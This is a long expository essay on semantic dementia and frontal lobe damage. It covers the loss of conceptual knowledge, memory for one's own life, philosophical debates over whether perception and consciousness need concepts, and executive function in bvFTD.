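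Anand and colleagues saw similar changes in drawings that 19 patients made when given an item's name. Some patients redrew the same animals over several years. One patient first drew a duck with a beak and two legs, but within a year drew it with four legs and a squarish body. Another patient's elephant still had a trunk when little else distinguished it from a cat. A third patient drew an aeroplane with four wings that looked just like the legs on his tiger. Patients often still knew how big an animal was after they had forgotten most of what it looked like.

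### Why rare and unusual things go first

The names patients use become more generic over time, as their drawings do. Bozeat and colleagues describe a patient who saw a picture of a duck four times over 18 months and called it a duck, then a swan, then a bird, and finally an animal.

One explanation is that related concepts share many of the same connections in the brain, so every encounter with a dog, cat or horse strengthens the connections that link being an animal with having four legs. Encounters with these animals don't strengthen the link between camels and humps. When disease weakens the whole network, common features survive longest because many concepts reinforce them. Knowledge of familiar things also lasts longer, because people have encountered them more often. The most vulnerable concepts should therefore be those that are both unfamiliar and unlike others of their kind.

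Patterson and colleagues tested this prediction on six tasks that do not obviously require knowledge of meaning. The patients read words aloud, spelled them, put verbs into the past tense, chose the real word from a pair, chose the real object from a pair, and copied drawings after a delay. Fourteen patients took all six tests, and all 84 of their scores on rare, atypical items were below the normal range. The same patients did well on most of the common, typical items, so they evidently understood the tasks.

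Their mistakes were usually reasonable guesses from a general rule. Patients might read "sew" to rhyme with "new", or prefer a camel without a hump to a real one. Given a choice between "khaki" and "kackey", the more impaired patients often picked the invented word because its spelling looks more normal. On rare words with unusual spellings, they scored below the 50% expected from guessing. In *Object recognition under semantic impairment*, Rogers, Hodges and colleagues showed 20 patients real animals beside made-up ones and found that the choice of made-up animals also matters. Patients can do well if the made-up animals break the usual patterns, so a good score does not necessarily mean that they know which animals exist.

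Other researchers, including the psychologist Max Coltheart, think that reading, spelling and recognising objects do not need conceptual knowledge, and that patients have trouble with them because the disease also damages nearby parts of the brain. In support of this view, a few people with semantic dementia read unusual words normally. Patterson and colleagues knew of three, one of whom later developed the usual difficulty. These exceptions are good evidence that a person can lose a lot of conceptual knowledge and still read such words correctly. But unrelated damage seems unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because it would have to produce the same kind of error in six very different tasks, and a single statistical factor accounted for 87% of the variation across those tasks and the patients' knowledge of meaning.

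### The hub-and-spoke model

The hub-and-spoke model proposes how the brain combines knowledge about a thing. Each spoke is a brain region that represents one kind of information, such as how a duck looks, sounds or moves, or what people call it. The hub, at the front of both temporal lobes, connects the spokes. It represents which things are alike in meaning even when they look or sound different, which lets a person match a quack to a picture of a duck. In this model, damage to the hub should affect every kind of knowledge about a thing, whether the person sees it, hears it, touches it or is given its name.

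One rival view is that the regions that process sight, sound, touch and action connect directly to one another, without a hub, and that their joint activity is the concept. Another is that semantic dementia impairs conceptual knowledge because it damages the visual regions along the underside of the temporal lobe, which represent the shape and colour of objects. On both views, as in the hub-and-spoke model, knowledge is spread over many regions.

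The breadth of the loss favours a hub, because patients fail with sounds, smells and flavours as well as pictures, and damage to visual representations alone would not explain this. Bozeat and colleagues tested another group of six patients and found that those who drew poorly from names also did poorly at naming and word-picture matching, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. DS, DC and IF also had trouble with abstract words, which don't refer to anything visible. When they had to choose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, they got only 13 or 14 out of 25 right, which is close to chance.

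Visual damage does seem to contribute later in the disease. *The degraded concept representation system in semantic dementia* analysed 43 sets of naming scores. At every stage, patients were better at naming things that were familiar and typical, and things that people know partly through sound, movement, touch or handling. Rich visual detail gave no advantage, and in the later stages patients did worse with things that people know mainly by colour and shape. According to the paper, the disease damages the hub first and then spreads back into the visual regions. Damage to both fits the evidence better than damage to either alone, but the evidence comes from picture naming, which itself depends on vision.

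Surgeons sometimes remove the front of one temporal lobe to treat epilepsy, and the operation usually causes only mild problems with meaning. These mild effects are consistent with a hub there if it spans both sides of the brain, because the remaining half could still perform much of the hub's function. Semantic dementia, by contrast, eventually damages both halves.

### What patients keep

Vision and reasoning can remain very good. DC named only 11 of the 64 drawings, yet she scored above the 95th percentile on a test in which people choose the missing piece of an abstract pattern. She also copied a complicated figure normally and counted dots and cubes without error, though she judged the position of a dot less accurately than healthy people (17 out of 20, against an average of 19.8). These results show that much of the spatial vision needed to find one's way around a town can survive,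 although the tests don't measure navigation itself. Some patients with severe semantic impairment can also repeat eight digits in order.

Knowledge of music sometimes survives semantic dementia better than other knowledge. *Relatively Preserved Knowledge of Music in Semantic Dementia*, by Hailstone, Omar and Warren, describes a patient with no musical training who still knew a good deal about music. *Hearing and dementia*, a review, suggests that melodies may last longer than everyday sounds because a melody, unlike a dog's bark, need not refer to anything else. In *Anatomical Correlates of Non-Verbal Perception in Dementia Patients*, people with semantic dementia were the only group who did poorly with everyday sounds, and their scores for these sounds did not correlate with their scores for melodies. However, the clearest evidence comes from individual patients, and others may lose music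 along with everything else.

Patients also keep some ability to learn. DM, a former surgeon who first noticed that he was forgetting the names of his instruments, practised words at home with dictionaries. Nestor and colleagues report that this slowed the loss of his vocabulary, at least for a while.

### Memory for one's own life

People with amnesia often remember the distant past better than recent years. Several studies have found the opposite in semantic dementia, a pattern known as a reverse gradient. Nestor and colleagues gave patient JH, a 58-year-old woman, 14 words such as "holiday" and "friend". For each word, she tried to recall an event from each of four periods of her life. Her memories from the last few years were more specific and detailed than those from the other three periods, which were about equally poor. But even her recent memories were worse than those of healthy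 people.

DM completed three yearly rounds of an interview about his past. By the third, his scores for events from childhood and early adulthood had fallen to about half the healthy average, while his score for recent events was still within the normal range. Facts that people no longer use may fade in a similar way. Nestor and colleagues cite a study in which British patients knew more about current coins than about shillings and half-crowns, which had gone out of use in the early 1970s.

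The reverse gradient, in which patients remember recent events better than old ones, fits the standard theory of consolidation, because the disease at first mostly spares the hippocampus but damages the cortex, on which old memories are supposed to depend. It is harder to explain with multiple trace theory, which ties all reliving to the hippocampus. Supporters of that theory suggested that damage to the frontal lobes made patients search their memories badly. Nestor and colleagues tested this by comparing nine people with semantic dementia and nine with bvFTD. Only those with semantic dementia showed the reverse gradient, so poor searching is probably not the explanation.

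But some patients do not show a reverse gradient. When other researchers showed EL 50 family photographs from across his life, he described events from every period well. The method may have made a difference, because the word "journey" is a poor reminder for someone who is forgetting what words mean, whereas a photograph shows the people and the place. Old memories may also depend more than recent ones on general knowledge to fill in what has faded. Nestor and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of knowledge could itself damage memories of events, and conclude that the evidence may be compatible with both theories.

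Piolino and colleagues (2003), in *Autobiographical Memory and Autonoetic Consciousness in a Case of Semantic Dementia*, examined whether AT, a patient at an early stage of the disease, relived his past or only knew about it. AT could recall events from every period of his life. For each memory, he said whether he remembered the event or just knew that it had happened. He said "remember" as often as healthy people did, for both old and recent events, but he could support these answers with details of the original situation only for events from the last five years.

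This is almost the reverse of KC, who knew facts about his life but did not feel that he was reliving any of it. AT may have really felt that he was reliving old events, but with little detail. He may also have had more detail in mind than he could put into words, or used the word "remember" more loosely than the researchers intended, which is a particular risk in a disease that destroys knowledge of what words mean. His case is reasonable evidence that autonoetic awareness of recent events can survive the early loss of concepts, but his answers about the distant past are harder to interpret.

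Irish and colleagues (2012) found that people with semantic dementia were poor at imagining events in their own future, although they could recall recent events relatively well. People with Alzheimer's disease had difficulty with both. A likely reason is that people recalling an event can draw on details they remember, but to imagine next summer's holiday they have to know what people do on holiday. KC's case suggested that imagining the future depends on the same capacity as reliving the past. Semantic dementia suggests that imagining the future also depends on general knowledge of the world, so a person could lose this ability in at least two ways.

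### What later stages take away

The contrast between lost knowledge and everything else is sharpest in the early and middle years. Anand and colleagues describe the degeneration later spreading backwards through the temporal lobes and forwards to the underside of the frontal lobes, while damage to the less affected side of the brain catches up with damage to the other. According to Nestor and colleagues, the hippocampus is also affected later.

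FM, a 59-year-old woman in the study by Bozeat and colleagues, shows how uneven the decline can be. She could not name any of the 64 drawings and scored 8 out of 30 on a general screening test, but she could still count dots perfectly and copy a complex figure almost as well as healthy people. She scored only 4 out of 10 for counting cubes in a drawing, and 6 out of 36 for drawing the figure from memory, against a healthy average of about 18. Some of her low scores may reflect trouble understanding the instructions, a growing problem when testing patients at this stage.

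Patients can usually repeat words long after they have forgotten what the words mean, but even this ability may eventually fail. Jefferies, Patterson and Lambon Ralph (2006), in *The Natural History of Late-stage "Pure" Semantic Dementia*, followed a woman known as MK, who had very severe semantic impairment but still cooperated with testing and, unusually, showed no change in behaviour or personality. Her illness began typically, but she later had difficulty repeating single words.

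## Does conscious experience need concepts?

A person with semantic dementia may copy a drawing of a duck quite well without knowing what a duck is. She evidently sees the drawing, so she doesn't need the concept of a duck to see it. What else follows is harder to say, because people who think concepts matter to experience may be making any of three claims.

The boldest claim is that a creature without concepts would have no experience at all. A patient with semantic dementia who lost every concept but remained conscious would refute it. A more modest claim is that concepts change how things look, sound or taste. Researchers would have to show that losing a concept leaves perception unchanged to refute this, even in cases where concepts seem to affect what healthy people perceive. The remaining claim is that grasping a meaning is itself an experience, distinct from any sights, sounds, images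 or emotions that come with it. It would be false if a patient who no longer understood a word had lost nothing from her experience of hearing it except those accompaniments.

### Shades of red

Philosophers have mostly argued about conceptualism, a narrower relative of the boldest claim. It holds that to perceive something, a person must have the concepts needed to describe what she perceives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* explains that John McDowell defends this view mainly because of how perception justifies belief. Someone who sees milk on the table has a good reason to believe that it is there. McDowell thinks that only a state with conceptual content can give a person a reason for a belief, so he concludes that perception must involve concepts. His opponents reply that an experience can make a belief more probable without being made up of concepts.

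Gareth Evans, who introduced the idea of nonconceptual content in 1982, asked whether people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. Most people can see that two paint samples are slightly different reds, but have only the concept "red" for both. Their experience therefore seems more detailed than their concepts.

McDowell answers that people do have a concept for each shade they see, which they can express by pointing at a sample and saying "that shade". Critics object that a real concept is one a person can use again, and people who can tell two shades apart side by side often cannot say a moment later which of the two they are looking at. Another objection is that seeing the shade enables a person to think of it as "that shade", so the seeing has to come first. Bill Brewer replies for McDowell that neither comes first, because seeing the shade consists in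 thinking of it in this way. Even if Brewer is right that people could always form such concepts, more argument is needed to show that they need them to see the shade.

Christopher Peacocke has tried to describe a kind of perceptual content that does not consist of concepts. His description specifies, for every point around the perceiver that she can distinguish, whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, hue, brightness and so on. Her experience is accurate if the space around her is filled in one of the ways that fit this specification, and she needs no concept of hue or orientation for that. The description is incomplete, because a tilted square can look like a square or like a diamond while every point stays the same. Peacocke therefore adds a further layer, in which the perceiver picks up the figure's symmetry either about lines through its sides or about lines through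 its corners. She does not need the concept of symmetry to do this.

Peacocke now gives most weight to an argument from animals and infants. A dog can presumably see a brown tree in green grass much as a person does, although it lacks our concepts of trees and grass. If people and dogs share this kind of experience, people do not need the concepts for it either.

McDowell has a good reply to the argument that semantic dementia settles the matter in favour of Evans and Peacocke. The patients have lost concepts such as "duck" and "violin", but may still be able to think "that shape" about what is in front of them. They can probably do so even after a short delay, since some drew abstract shapes normally from memory. So the disease refutes the view that people must know what a thing is to see it, which McDowell never held.

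The answer also depends on what counts as having a concept. On a demanding definition, having the concept of a duck includes being ready to make the right inferences about ducks, such as that they have two legs. A patient who draws a duck with four legs has at least partly lost that concept. On a looser definition, having the concept only requires being able to tell ducks from other things, which many patients can still do to some extent. Dogs and infants also have many concepts by that definition, so the argument from animals is much weaker.

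### Could someone with no concepts be conscious?

Evans thought that perception represents the world without concepts, but that information from the senses becomes a conscious experience only when it feeds into a system that thinks, reasons and applies concepts. He cited blindsight, in which visual information guides people's guesses but not their plans.

Bermúdez and Macpherson, in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, argue that Evans got this backwards. People with blindsight may be unable to use the information in their reasoning *because* they do not experience it. And even if all the experiences of a person who can reason feed into her reasoning, it doesn't follow that a creature that cannot reason has no experiences. This seems right. That a healthy person's toothache affects her plans is a poor reason to think a newborn cannot feel pain.

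*The Psychofunctionalist Argument Against Nonconceptualism* offers a more careful case for the boldest claim, at least for vision. It has four steps:

1. What makes a state a conscious visual experience is its causes and effects, as the best scientific psychology describes them.
2. According to Melvyn Goodale and David Milner, the fine control of reaching and grasping comes from unconscious visual processing, while conscious vision mainly produces judgements and beliefs that people use in planning.
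3. Nobody can judge or believe anything without concepts.
4. So a person with no concepts could not be in a state with the right effects, and could not have a conscious visual experience.

The second step draws on patients such as DF, who cannot report the angle of a slot but turns her hand correctly to put a card through it. The first step is easier to doubt. The paper illustrates it with a theory in which pain causes anxiety and anxiety causes upset stomachs. If these effects defined pain and anxiety, a person without a stomach could feel neither. The paper acknowledges that this result may be implausible, and people who have had their stomachs removed do still feel pain. One way to avoid this result is to define an experience by the effects it *typically* has in human beings. A patient could then have the experience even if it no longer led her to the usual judgement.

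The evidence from semantic dementia is relevant to this dispute but does not settle it, because no patient in the studies had lost all concepts. Even JG, who could name almost nothing, understood what the researchers wanted her to do, which takes a good deal of conceptual knowledge. A patient with no concepts could not follow test instructions or say what she saw, so researchers would have to judge from her behaviour and emotions alone whether she was conscious.

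Still, patients can lose so much conceptual knowledge and remain so clearly conscious that this counts against the boldest claim, that experience depends on concepts in general. If it did, we would expect experience to shrink or fade as patients lost their concepts. Instead, patients who cannot say what they are eating apparently still like or dislike the taste. A defender could reply that a few basic concepts, such as thing, place or cause, are enough. That is possible, but the defender would then need to say which concepts matter and why, and would have given up the idea that our ordinary knowledge of the world makes us conscious.

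The same dispute arises among people who believe in nonconceptual content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peacocke once denied that a creature with no concepts at all could represent the world, but José Luis Bermúdez argued against this and Peacocke later changed his mind. Infants and animals are probably better evidence on this point than patients, because patients always have some knowledge left and spent decades using the knowledge they have lost.

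### Grey bananas

There is much better evidence that knowledge changes how things look. *Perception and the Reach of Phenomenal Content* (Bayne, 2009) describes an experiment in which people adjusted the colour of a photographed banana until it looked grey. They made it slightly blue. When the banana was actually grey, they said it looked yellowish, apparently because they knew bananas are yellow.

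The philosopher Fiona Macpherson points out that a concept could cause this experience without being part of it. Knowing about bananas may affect what people see, but somebody who had never heard of bananas could see the same faint yellow by looking at an object that really was faintly yellow.

Researchers could give the same task to a patient with semantic dementia who no longer knows what a banana is. If the patient adjusted the banana to a true grey, the concept was probably responsible for the yellowish look. But either result could mislead. The brain's visual areas may store the link between the banana's shape and yellow, so the effect could survive the loss of the concept. The disease also eventually damages visual areas, so the effect might disappear for reasons that have little to do with concepts. Researchers could reduce the second problem by comparing objects within one patient.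 If she still knew what bananas were but had forgotten what carrots were, and grey bananas looked yellowish to her but grey carrots did not look orange, general visual damage would be a poor explanation.

For now, the claim that concepts change perception rests mainly on studies of healthy people, and nothing known about semantic dementia refutes it. Copying and matching tests show that patients see shapes accurately, but these tests would not detect a slight change in how colours look to patients or in which parts of an object stand out.

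### Hearing a language one understands

Someone who doesn't know French hears a recording of "il fait froid" ("it is cold") as a run of sounds. After she learns French, the same recording seems quite different to her. Philosophers who hold the "liberal view" take this as evidence that understanding has an experiential character of its own. They make a similar argument from the sentence "visiting relatives can be boring", which can mean that the relatives are boring or that visiting them is. The sounds are identical, but hearing the sentence with one meaning seems different from hearing it with the other.

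Their opponents, called conservatives, accept that the experience changes but explain the change without appealing to meaning. Michael Tye, whose reply Bayne quotes, points out that a person who knows French hears where one word stops and the next begins. She may also picture a cold day, find the words familiar, react to them emotionally, and listen with less effort. Other conservatives ask people to examine their own thoughts. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich say that, as far as they can tell, believing that 17 is a prime number feels no different from believing that 19 is. Psychologists had much the same argument early in the twentieth century, when a group in Würzburg reported thoughts without images and Wilhelm Wundt and Edward Titchener did not believe them.

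Liberals also need to explain how thinking differs from perceiving. Bayne and McClelland note that anyone who believes thoughts have an experiential character cannot explain the difference by saying that perceiving is an experience and thinking is not.

Semantic dementia produces something close to the French example in reverse. It is a better test in one respect, because a patient who repeats "violin" without understanding it evidently still picks out the word as a unit. If hearing the word is now a different experience for her, Tye's point about word boundaries probably can't explain the difference. His other suggestions still could, since someone who has forgotten what a violin is will not picture one or feel moved by the thought of its sound, and the word may no longer seem familiar.

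### Kemmerer's argument

Kemmerer (2015), in *Are we ever aware of concepts*, draws on neuropsychology to defend the conservative view that people are only ever aware of sensations, movements, emotions and mental images. On this view, concepts give these experiences their meaning, and may even alter them, but never become conscious themselves. When someone understands a sentence, she is aware of how the words sound, and the sound gives her access to a meaning that remains unconscious.

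Kemmerer's main philosophical argument is that experiences are specific, while concepts are general. We see a particular chair from a particular angle, but the concept of a chair covers all chairs from all angles. It is hard to say what an experience of "chairness" could be like. Jesse Prinz, from whom Kemmerer takes the example, asks whether it would be a chair seen from nowhere or from several places at once. The argument also applies to concepts of individual people, because Bill Clinton can look different in countless ways while the concept of him stays much the same.

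This is a good argument against the idea that people *see* or *picture* chairness, but liberals need not say that they do. They think understanding is a different kind of experience from seeing, so it need not have a viewpoint. The tip-of-the-tongue state is a fairer test. Suppose someone is thinking of a pterodactyl but can't recall the word. Kemmerer thinks that without the picture of the animal, any words she is saying to herself, and the frustration of searching, nothing would be left in her awareness. A liberal would say that she would still be aware of which animal she means. Introspection gives no obvious way to decide between them.

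Some single cells at the front of the temporal lobes respond to almost any picture of a particular person, and their activity tracks whether the patient reports seeing the picture. Stanislas Dehaene, a workspace theorist, thinks these cells reveal the contents of consciousness. Kemmerer replies that people with damage to this region, including those with semantic dementia, fail to recognise famous faces but still consciously see them. The cells therefore seem to identify the face, while visual areas further back produce the experience of seeing it.

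The patients can see a face without knowing whose it is, but so can anyone who looks at a stranger. Recognising a face might still add something to the experience. A woman who passes her brother in the street may see every detail of his face before she realises who he is, and her experience might change when she does. The patients support the conservative view only if nothing of this kind is missing when they look at a face they used to know. Kemmerer says only that losing the knowledge would *probably* make no significant difference apart from images and subtle effects on perception. Kemmerer also admits that the article is biased towards the conservative view and that the debate is far from over.

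If Kemmerer is right, workspace theory and integrated information theory count too much as conscious, because both allow abstract concepts to be part of experience. Prinz's theory excludes them. On his account, experience arises at the middle levels of sensory processing, where the brain represents things in detail and from a viewpoint, when attention makes this information available to working memory. This fits patients who see well but understand little. However, Prinz also ties consciousness to a particular rhythm of brain activity, and Kemmerer notes that this rhythm also increases in areas that deal with concepts. Semantic dementia doesn't count strongly against the other two theories either, because both are compatible with patients losing some of the contents of consciousness and keeping the rest.

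### Losing the rabbit

Budson and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. In the later stages of semantic dementia or Alzheimer's disease, a person may not know what a rabbit is, and they regard this as the loss of a form of consciousness of rabbits. This follows from their theory that semantic memory is part of the system that produces consciousness.

The claim is plausible if being conscious of rabbits means having knowledge about them available. A patient who doesn't know what a rabbit is has certainly lost this access, since she can't think about rabbits, expect one to hop, or tell anyone that there is one on the lawn. The claim is controversial if it means that the animal on the lawn also looks or feels different to her. Liberals and conservatives disagree about whether it does, and Budson and colleagues offer no separate evidence on this question. They would probably reject the question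 in this form, since they doubt that experience and access are really distinct.

They also report that patients who have completely lost a concept do not realise that anything is wrong, and assume they have never come across the thing before. Their lack of concern supports neither side, because we would expect it whether or not something had gone missing from their experience. If something had, they would need the lost concept to notice its absence.

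### Copying what one cannot recognise

People with associative agnosia can see the shapes of objects but cannot recognise them by sight. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber called the condition "a normal percept stripped of its meaning". Bayne discusses a patient whom Alan Rubens and Frank Benson described in 1971. Shown a stethoscope, the patient reported seeing "a long cord with a round thing at the end" and asked whether it might be a watch. He made excellent copies of drawings he could not name, and matched drawings so carefully that he sometimes mistook flaws in the paper for part of the picture.

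Unlike people with semantic dementia, he still knew what these things were, and he identified objects as soon as he touched them. His case therefore shows that a person can see an object without applying the right concept to it. Semantic dementia shows that this is possible even when the person lacks the concept. Because he also kept his vocabulary, he was better able to describe what he saw.

Bayne uses the case to support the liberal view. He argues it is extremely plausible that a pipe no longer looked to the patient as it once had. Since the patient still saw its shape and colour normally, the difference must be that he no longer saw it *as a pipe*. Bayne concludes that seeing things as pipes or combs is part of visual experience.

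One reply is that recognising a pipe means seeing its shape and then forming a belief about it, so the patient had lost only the belief. Bayne answers that other people could supply the belief without restoring normal recognition. When the examiner told him what an object was, the patient would often say that he saw it now, and he could point out the stem and bowl of a pipe. But if the examiner then suggested that it was not a pipe, the patient said, "I would take your word for it." He never wavered like this about things he had touched or heard. Even this partial recovery was temporary, and Bayne notes that other reports of the condition do not mention it.

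Brogaard (2012), in *Do we perceive natural kind properties*, responds that healthy people's brains may classify objects unconsciously during visual processing. If the patient's brain no longer did this, he would be less sure of what he was looking at, even if his conscious vision was the same as anyone else's. Brogaard also considers an expert and a novice looking at the same elm. The tree seems familiar to the expert and seems to be an elm, but Brogaard thinks this seeming is a separate state that accompanies the visual experience. On this explanation, the expert's and the novice's experiences still differ as a whole, but the difference is not visual.

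The weak point in Bayne's argument is the assumption that the pipe looked different to the patient. The patient's remark that he saw it now is some evidence for this. But he could also point out the parts once he knew what to look for, so perhaps the name changed how he divided up the shape, which a conservative could accept. Another problem is that most people with associative agnosia have some trouble with basic vision. Bayne replies that some of them see no worse than patients who recognise objects normally. This makes poor vision an unlikely explanation for their failure to recognise things, but it doesn't rule out subtle changes in how things look.

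Neither condition shows whether understanding has an experiential character of its own. Better reports might help a little. People with semantic dementia may lack the words to describe how their experience has changed, and may not remember what it was like before, but someone at an early stage could compare a word she still understands with one she doesn't, without having to remember anything. She might well report a difference, but a conservative would attribute it to images, familiarity or puzzlement. Philosophers with no such impairment disagree about whether seeing a tomato *as a tomato* is part of what it is like to look at one, so a patient's answer is unlikely to persuade them.

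## Executive function in frontotemporal dementia and frontal lobe injury

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) mainly impairs control of conduct, emotion and attention. Someone with bvFTD may pick up a stranger's comb and start using it, but usually still knows what a comb is, which someone with semantic dementia may not. If consciousness depended on such control, people who lost it should have less experience, or none.

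### The parts of executive function

Psychologists divide executive function in various ways, but most lists include the abilities in this table.

| Ability | A standard test | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Tower of London | Move coloured beads between pegs to match a pattern in as few moves as possible |
| Inhibition | Go/no-go | Press a button at one signal and hold back at another |
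| Switching | Card sorting | Work out whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes |
| Producing ideas | Verbal fluency | Say as many words as possible beginning with a given letter in one minute |
| Manipulating information in working memory | Backward digits | Repeat a list of digits in reverse order |

A patient can fail one of these tests and pass the others. *Dysexecutive Syndrome Diagnostic Criteria and Validation Study* (2010) found that the profile of impairment varies between patients and between diseases. It also distinguished cognitive from behavioural problems, and found that both make people less able to live independently.

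Each test of executive function also requires other abilities. To sort cards, a person has to see them clearly, remember whether the last attempt was right, and care about doing well. A low score may come from a problem with any of these, and damage outside the frontal lobes can also lower scores.

### Good scores and disordered conduct

On average, people with bvFTD do worse than healthy people on executive tests, but some score normally, especially early in the disease, when their conduct may already be badly disordered. The diagnosis doesn't require a low score either. Under the criteria that most researchers have used since 2011, someone whose behaviour or thinking is getting progressively worse must show three of six features. Only one of these concerns test scores, and the others are all changes in behaviour: disinhibition, apathy, loss of empathy, compulsive or repetitive behaviour,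 and changes in eating.

The location of the damage probably explains much of this. In *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, Loring and Meador (2006) report that damage to the outer surface of the frontal lobes makes it hard to form hypotheses and switch between rules, which card sorting and fluency tests can detect. Damage to the underside mostly changes personality, and people may become impulsive, irritable and less worried. Damage to the inner surface reduces spontaneous activity. Patients with this damage who cooperate may still do adequately on many tests, though less well on go/no-go. Since bvFTD mainly affects the underside and inner surface, some of the most widely used tests can miss it.

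EVR, an accountant, had superior measured intelligence after frontal lobe damage, but his conduct was badly impaired. When he was 35, a surgeon removed a large tumour that had been pressing on both frontal lobes, and their undersides and lower inner surfaces were left damaged. He went back to work after three months, but then left his job to go into business with a former colleague who had been fired, and lost all his savings. Several employers dismissed him, mostly for lateness and disorganisation, and he was divorced twice.

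bvFTD is therefore a less clean case of lost executive function than people often assume. Patients with normal scores may still have the executive function that the tests measure, and patients with very low scores have often lost other abilities as well. O'Callaghan, Shine and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal atrophy and intrinsic brain network dysfunction relate to alterations in mind wandering*, note that people with bvFTD have episodic memory problems comparable to those in Alzheimer's disease.

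### Apathy, pleasure and the pull of objects

Families often notice that a person with bvFTD no longer starts anything, shows little emotion, or seems unmoved when someone else is upset. These changes in behaviour are easier to observe than changes in the person's feelings. A man who sits in a chair all day might be bored, contented or feeling very little.

Some patients also seem to lose pleasure in hobbies, music or company. But others become very keen on sweet food, so the loss may not extend to every kind of pleasure. Frontal injury can have similarly uneven effects. Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues, in *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, describe PG, a woman whose herpes encephalitis had damaged much of the prefrontal cortex on both sides and parts of the temporal lobes. She was impulsive at some times and apathetic at others, and she acted on her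 own initiative only to satisfy a heightened urge to eat and play games. She probably enjoyed both, but people can want something without enjoying it much, as when a smoker craves a cigarette and gets little pleasure from it.

Some people with frontal damage use objects merely because they can see them. A patient who notices a pen on the doctor's desk may start writing with it, though nobody has asked her to. Loring and Meador call this utilisation behaviour and list it among the effects of damage to the underside of the frontal lobes. She evidently recognises the pen and knows what it is for, but seems unable to leave it alone.

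Using an object does not by itself prove experience, because healthy people also use objects absent-mindedly. But it raises the possibility that the immediate surroundings take up more of these patients' experience than of other people's.

### Mind-wandering in bvFTD

O'Callaghan and colleagues tested this possibility in 35 people with bvFTD, 24 with Alzheimer's disease and 37 healthy older people. Researchers usually study mind-wandering by giving people a task and asking them to notice when their thoughts drift from it. This requires people to do two things at once and monitor their own thoughts, both of which are difficult for people with dementia.

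This study used a much easier method. Participants looked at a coloured shape on a screen, such as a blue square, and then said what they had been thinking. They did this nine times, for periods ranging from 20 seconds or less to at least 90 seconds. The researchers scored each answer from level 1, for thoughts tied to the shape (such as that a circle is yellow), to level 4, for thoughts unrelated to the shape or the task (such as a grandchild's wedding). Only the highest level the person reached in each period counted.

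People with bvFTD gave more level 1 answers than people with Alzheimer's disease or healthy people, and fewer level 4 answers than healthy people. The researchers also subtracted each person's percentage of level 1 answers from their percentage of level 4 answers. For example, someone who gave five level 4 answers and two level 1 answers out of nine would score about +33. The bvFTD group scored significantly lower than the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

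Greater overall severity is a poor explanation for the difference between the two diseases, because the patients had been ill for similar lengths of time and those with Alzheimer's disease had more general cognitive impairment. Poor episodic memory doesn't explain it either, if both diseases impair it to a similar degree. However, the two groups of patients did not differ significantly in how often they reached level 4. The difference was that people's thoughts stayed on the shape more often in bvFTD.

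Some patients may have had other thoughts and not mentioned them. An apathetic man who says "a blue square" and then stops gets a 1, whatever else he was thinking. But every group scored higher when the shape stayed on the screen longer, which we would not expect if the patients had simply given the shortest answer each time. So the finding probably reflects, at least partly, what they were thinking.

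It is less clear that frontal damage was responsible. Among the patients, lower scores on the index went with tissue loss in the underside of the frontal lobes, but also in the left hippocampus, the insula and structures deep in the brain. People with more limited damage provide better evidence. *A Mind Free to Wander* describes a study by Bertossi and Ciaramelli of patients with damage to the lower inner part of the prefrontal cortex on both sides. Their minds wandered less often than other people's, mostly to the present and never to the future.

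These patients were no more likely than other participants to say they didn't know what they had been thinking about, so they probably had fewer daydreams, rather than just failing to notice them. The amnesic patients whom McCormick and colleagues followed for two days also thought mainly about the present, but their minds wandered as often as anyone's. Damage to the hippocampus may therefore change what people daydream about, while damage to this part of the frontal lobes also makes them daydream less.

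Losing much of one's daydreaming changes what a person experiences, but someone who thinks only about the blue square in front of her is still conscious of it.

### Enjoying a sunset

Budson and colleagues hold that people with bvFTD can enjoy a sunset as well as anyone. This fits their theory that each region of the cortex supports its own kind of awareness, since frontal damage would leave visual awareness intact.

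There is little reason to doubt that patients see the sunset, because the disease largely spares the visual areas at the back of the brain, at least early on. It is much less certain that they enjoy it as much as other people do, because the disease often blunts emotion.

Researchers could show patients and healthy people films of sunsets and of something dull, such as a car park. They could ask how pleasant each film was while it was playing, record facial expressions and heart rate, and let people choose how long to watch. Budson and colleagues' view would gain strong support if even very apathetic patients responded to the sunsets much as healthy people did. It would be hard to defend if patients rated the sunset and the car park about equally and showed no physical response to either.

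Mixed results would be harder to interpret. A patient who says "lovely" while nothing else about him changes may just be being polite, and people with bvFTD are often poor judges of how they have changed. A patient whose face stays blank while his heart rate clearly changes may feel more than he shows. One who turns away early may lack the motivation to keep watching, even if he was enjoying it.

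The findings on mind-wandering could mean that patients enjoy a sunset less than other people do, or more. Many people enjoy a sunset partly because it reminds them of other evenings. A patient whose thoughts stay on what is in front of him may miss that, but he may be more absorbed in the colours. Patients also differ greatly. It is reasonable to believe that most of them see the sunset and that some enjoy it, but the evidence does not show that they do so as well as anyone.

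### Four people with frontal lobe damage

bvFTD spares much of the prefrontal cortex at first and damages other regions later, so researchers testing whether consciousness requires the prefrontal cortex often study other kinds of frontal damage. Boly and colleagues discuss four people with such damage, all of whom remained conscious.

Patient A was the first of them to become well known. The neurologist Richard Brickner studied him after surgeons had removed large parts of both his frontal lobes. According to Boly and colleagues, the operation spared only Broca's area, which is important for producing speech, and an area involved in planning movements. Patient A once visited the Neurological Institute in a party of five that included two distinguished neurologists. Nobody noticed anything unusual about him for more than an hour, until someone pointed it out.

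A man who can tour a hospital and make conversation for an hour is clearly conscious, but the tour is weak evidence about his executive function because following a guide demands very little planning. Even experts can miss serious behavioural problems in a person they have just met. Phineas Gage was a railway foreman who survived an iron bar passing through the front of his brain in 1848. Loring and Meador recount that Henry Bigelow of Harvard Medical School examined him and declared him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". Gage's employers, who had known him before the injury, found him so changed that they would not give him back his job.

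KM fractured his skull when he was 16, damaging both frontal lobes. He developed severe epilepsy, became violent and stubborn, and sometimes went out in winter without proper clothes. When he was 27, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of both frontal lobes to treat the epilepsy. KM's IQ was 83 before the operation and 94 two months after it. The second IQ test was a different version with no vocabulary section, so the scores are not strictly comparable. His score on another test also rose, from 63 to 71, but practice may have helped.

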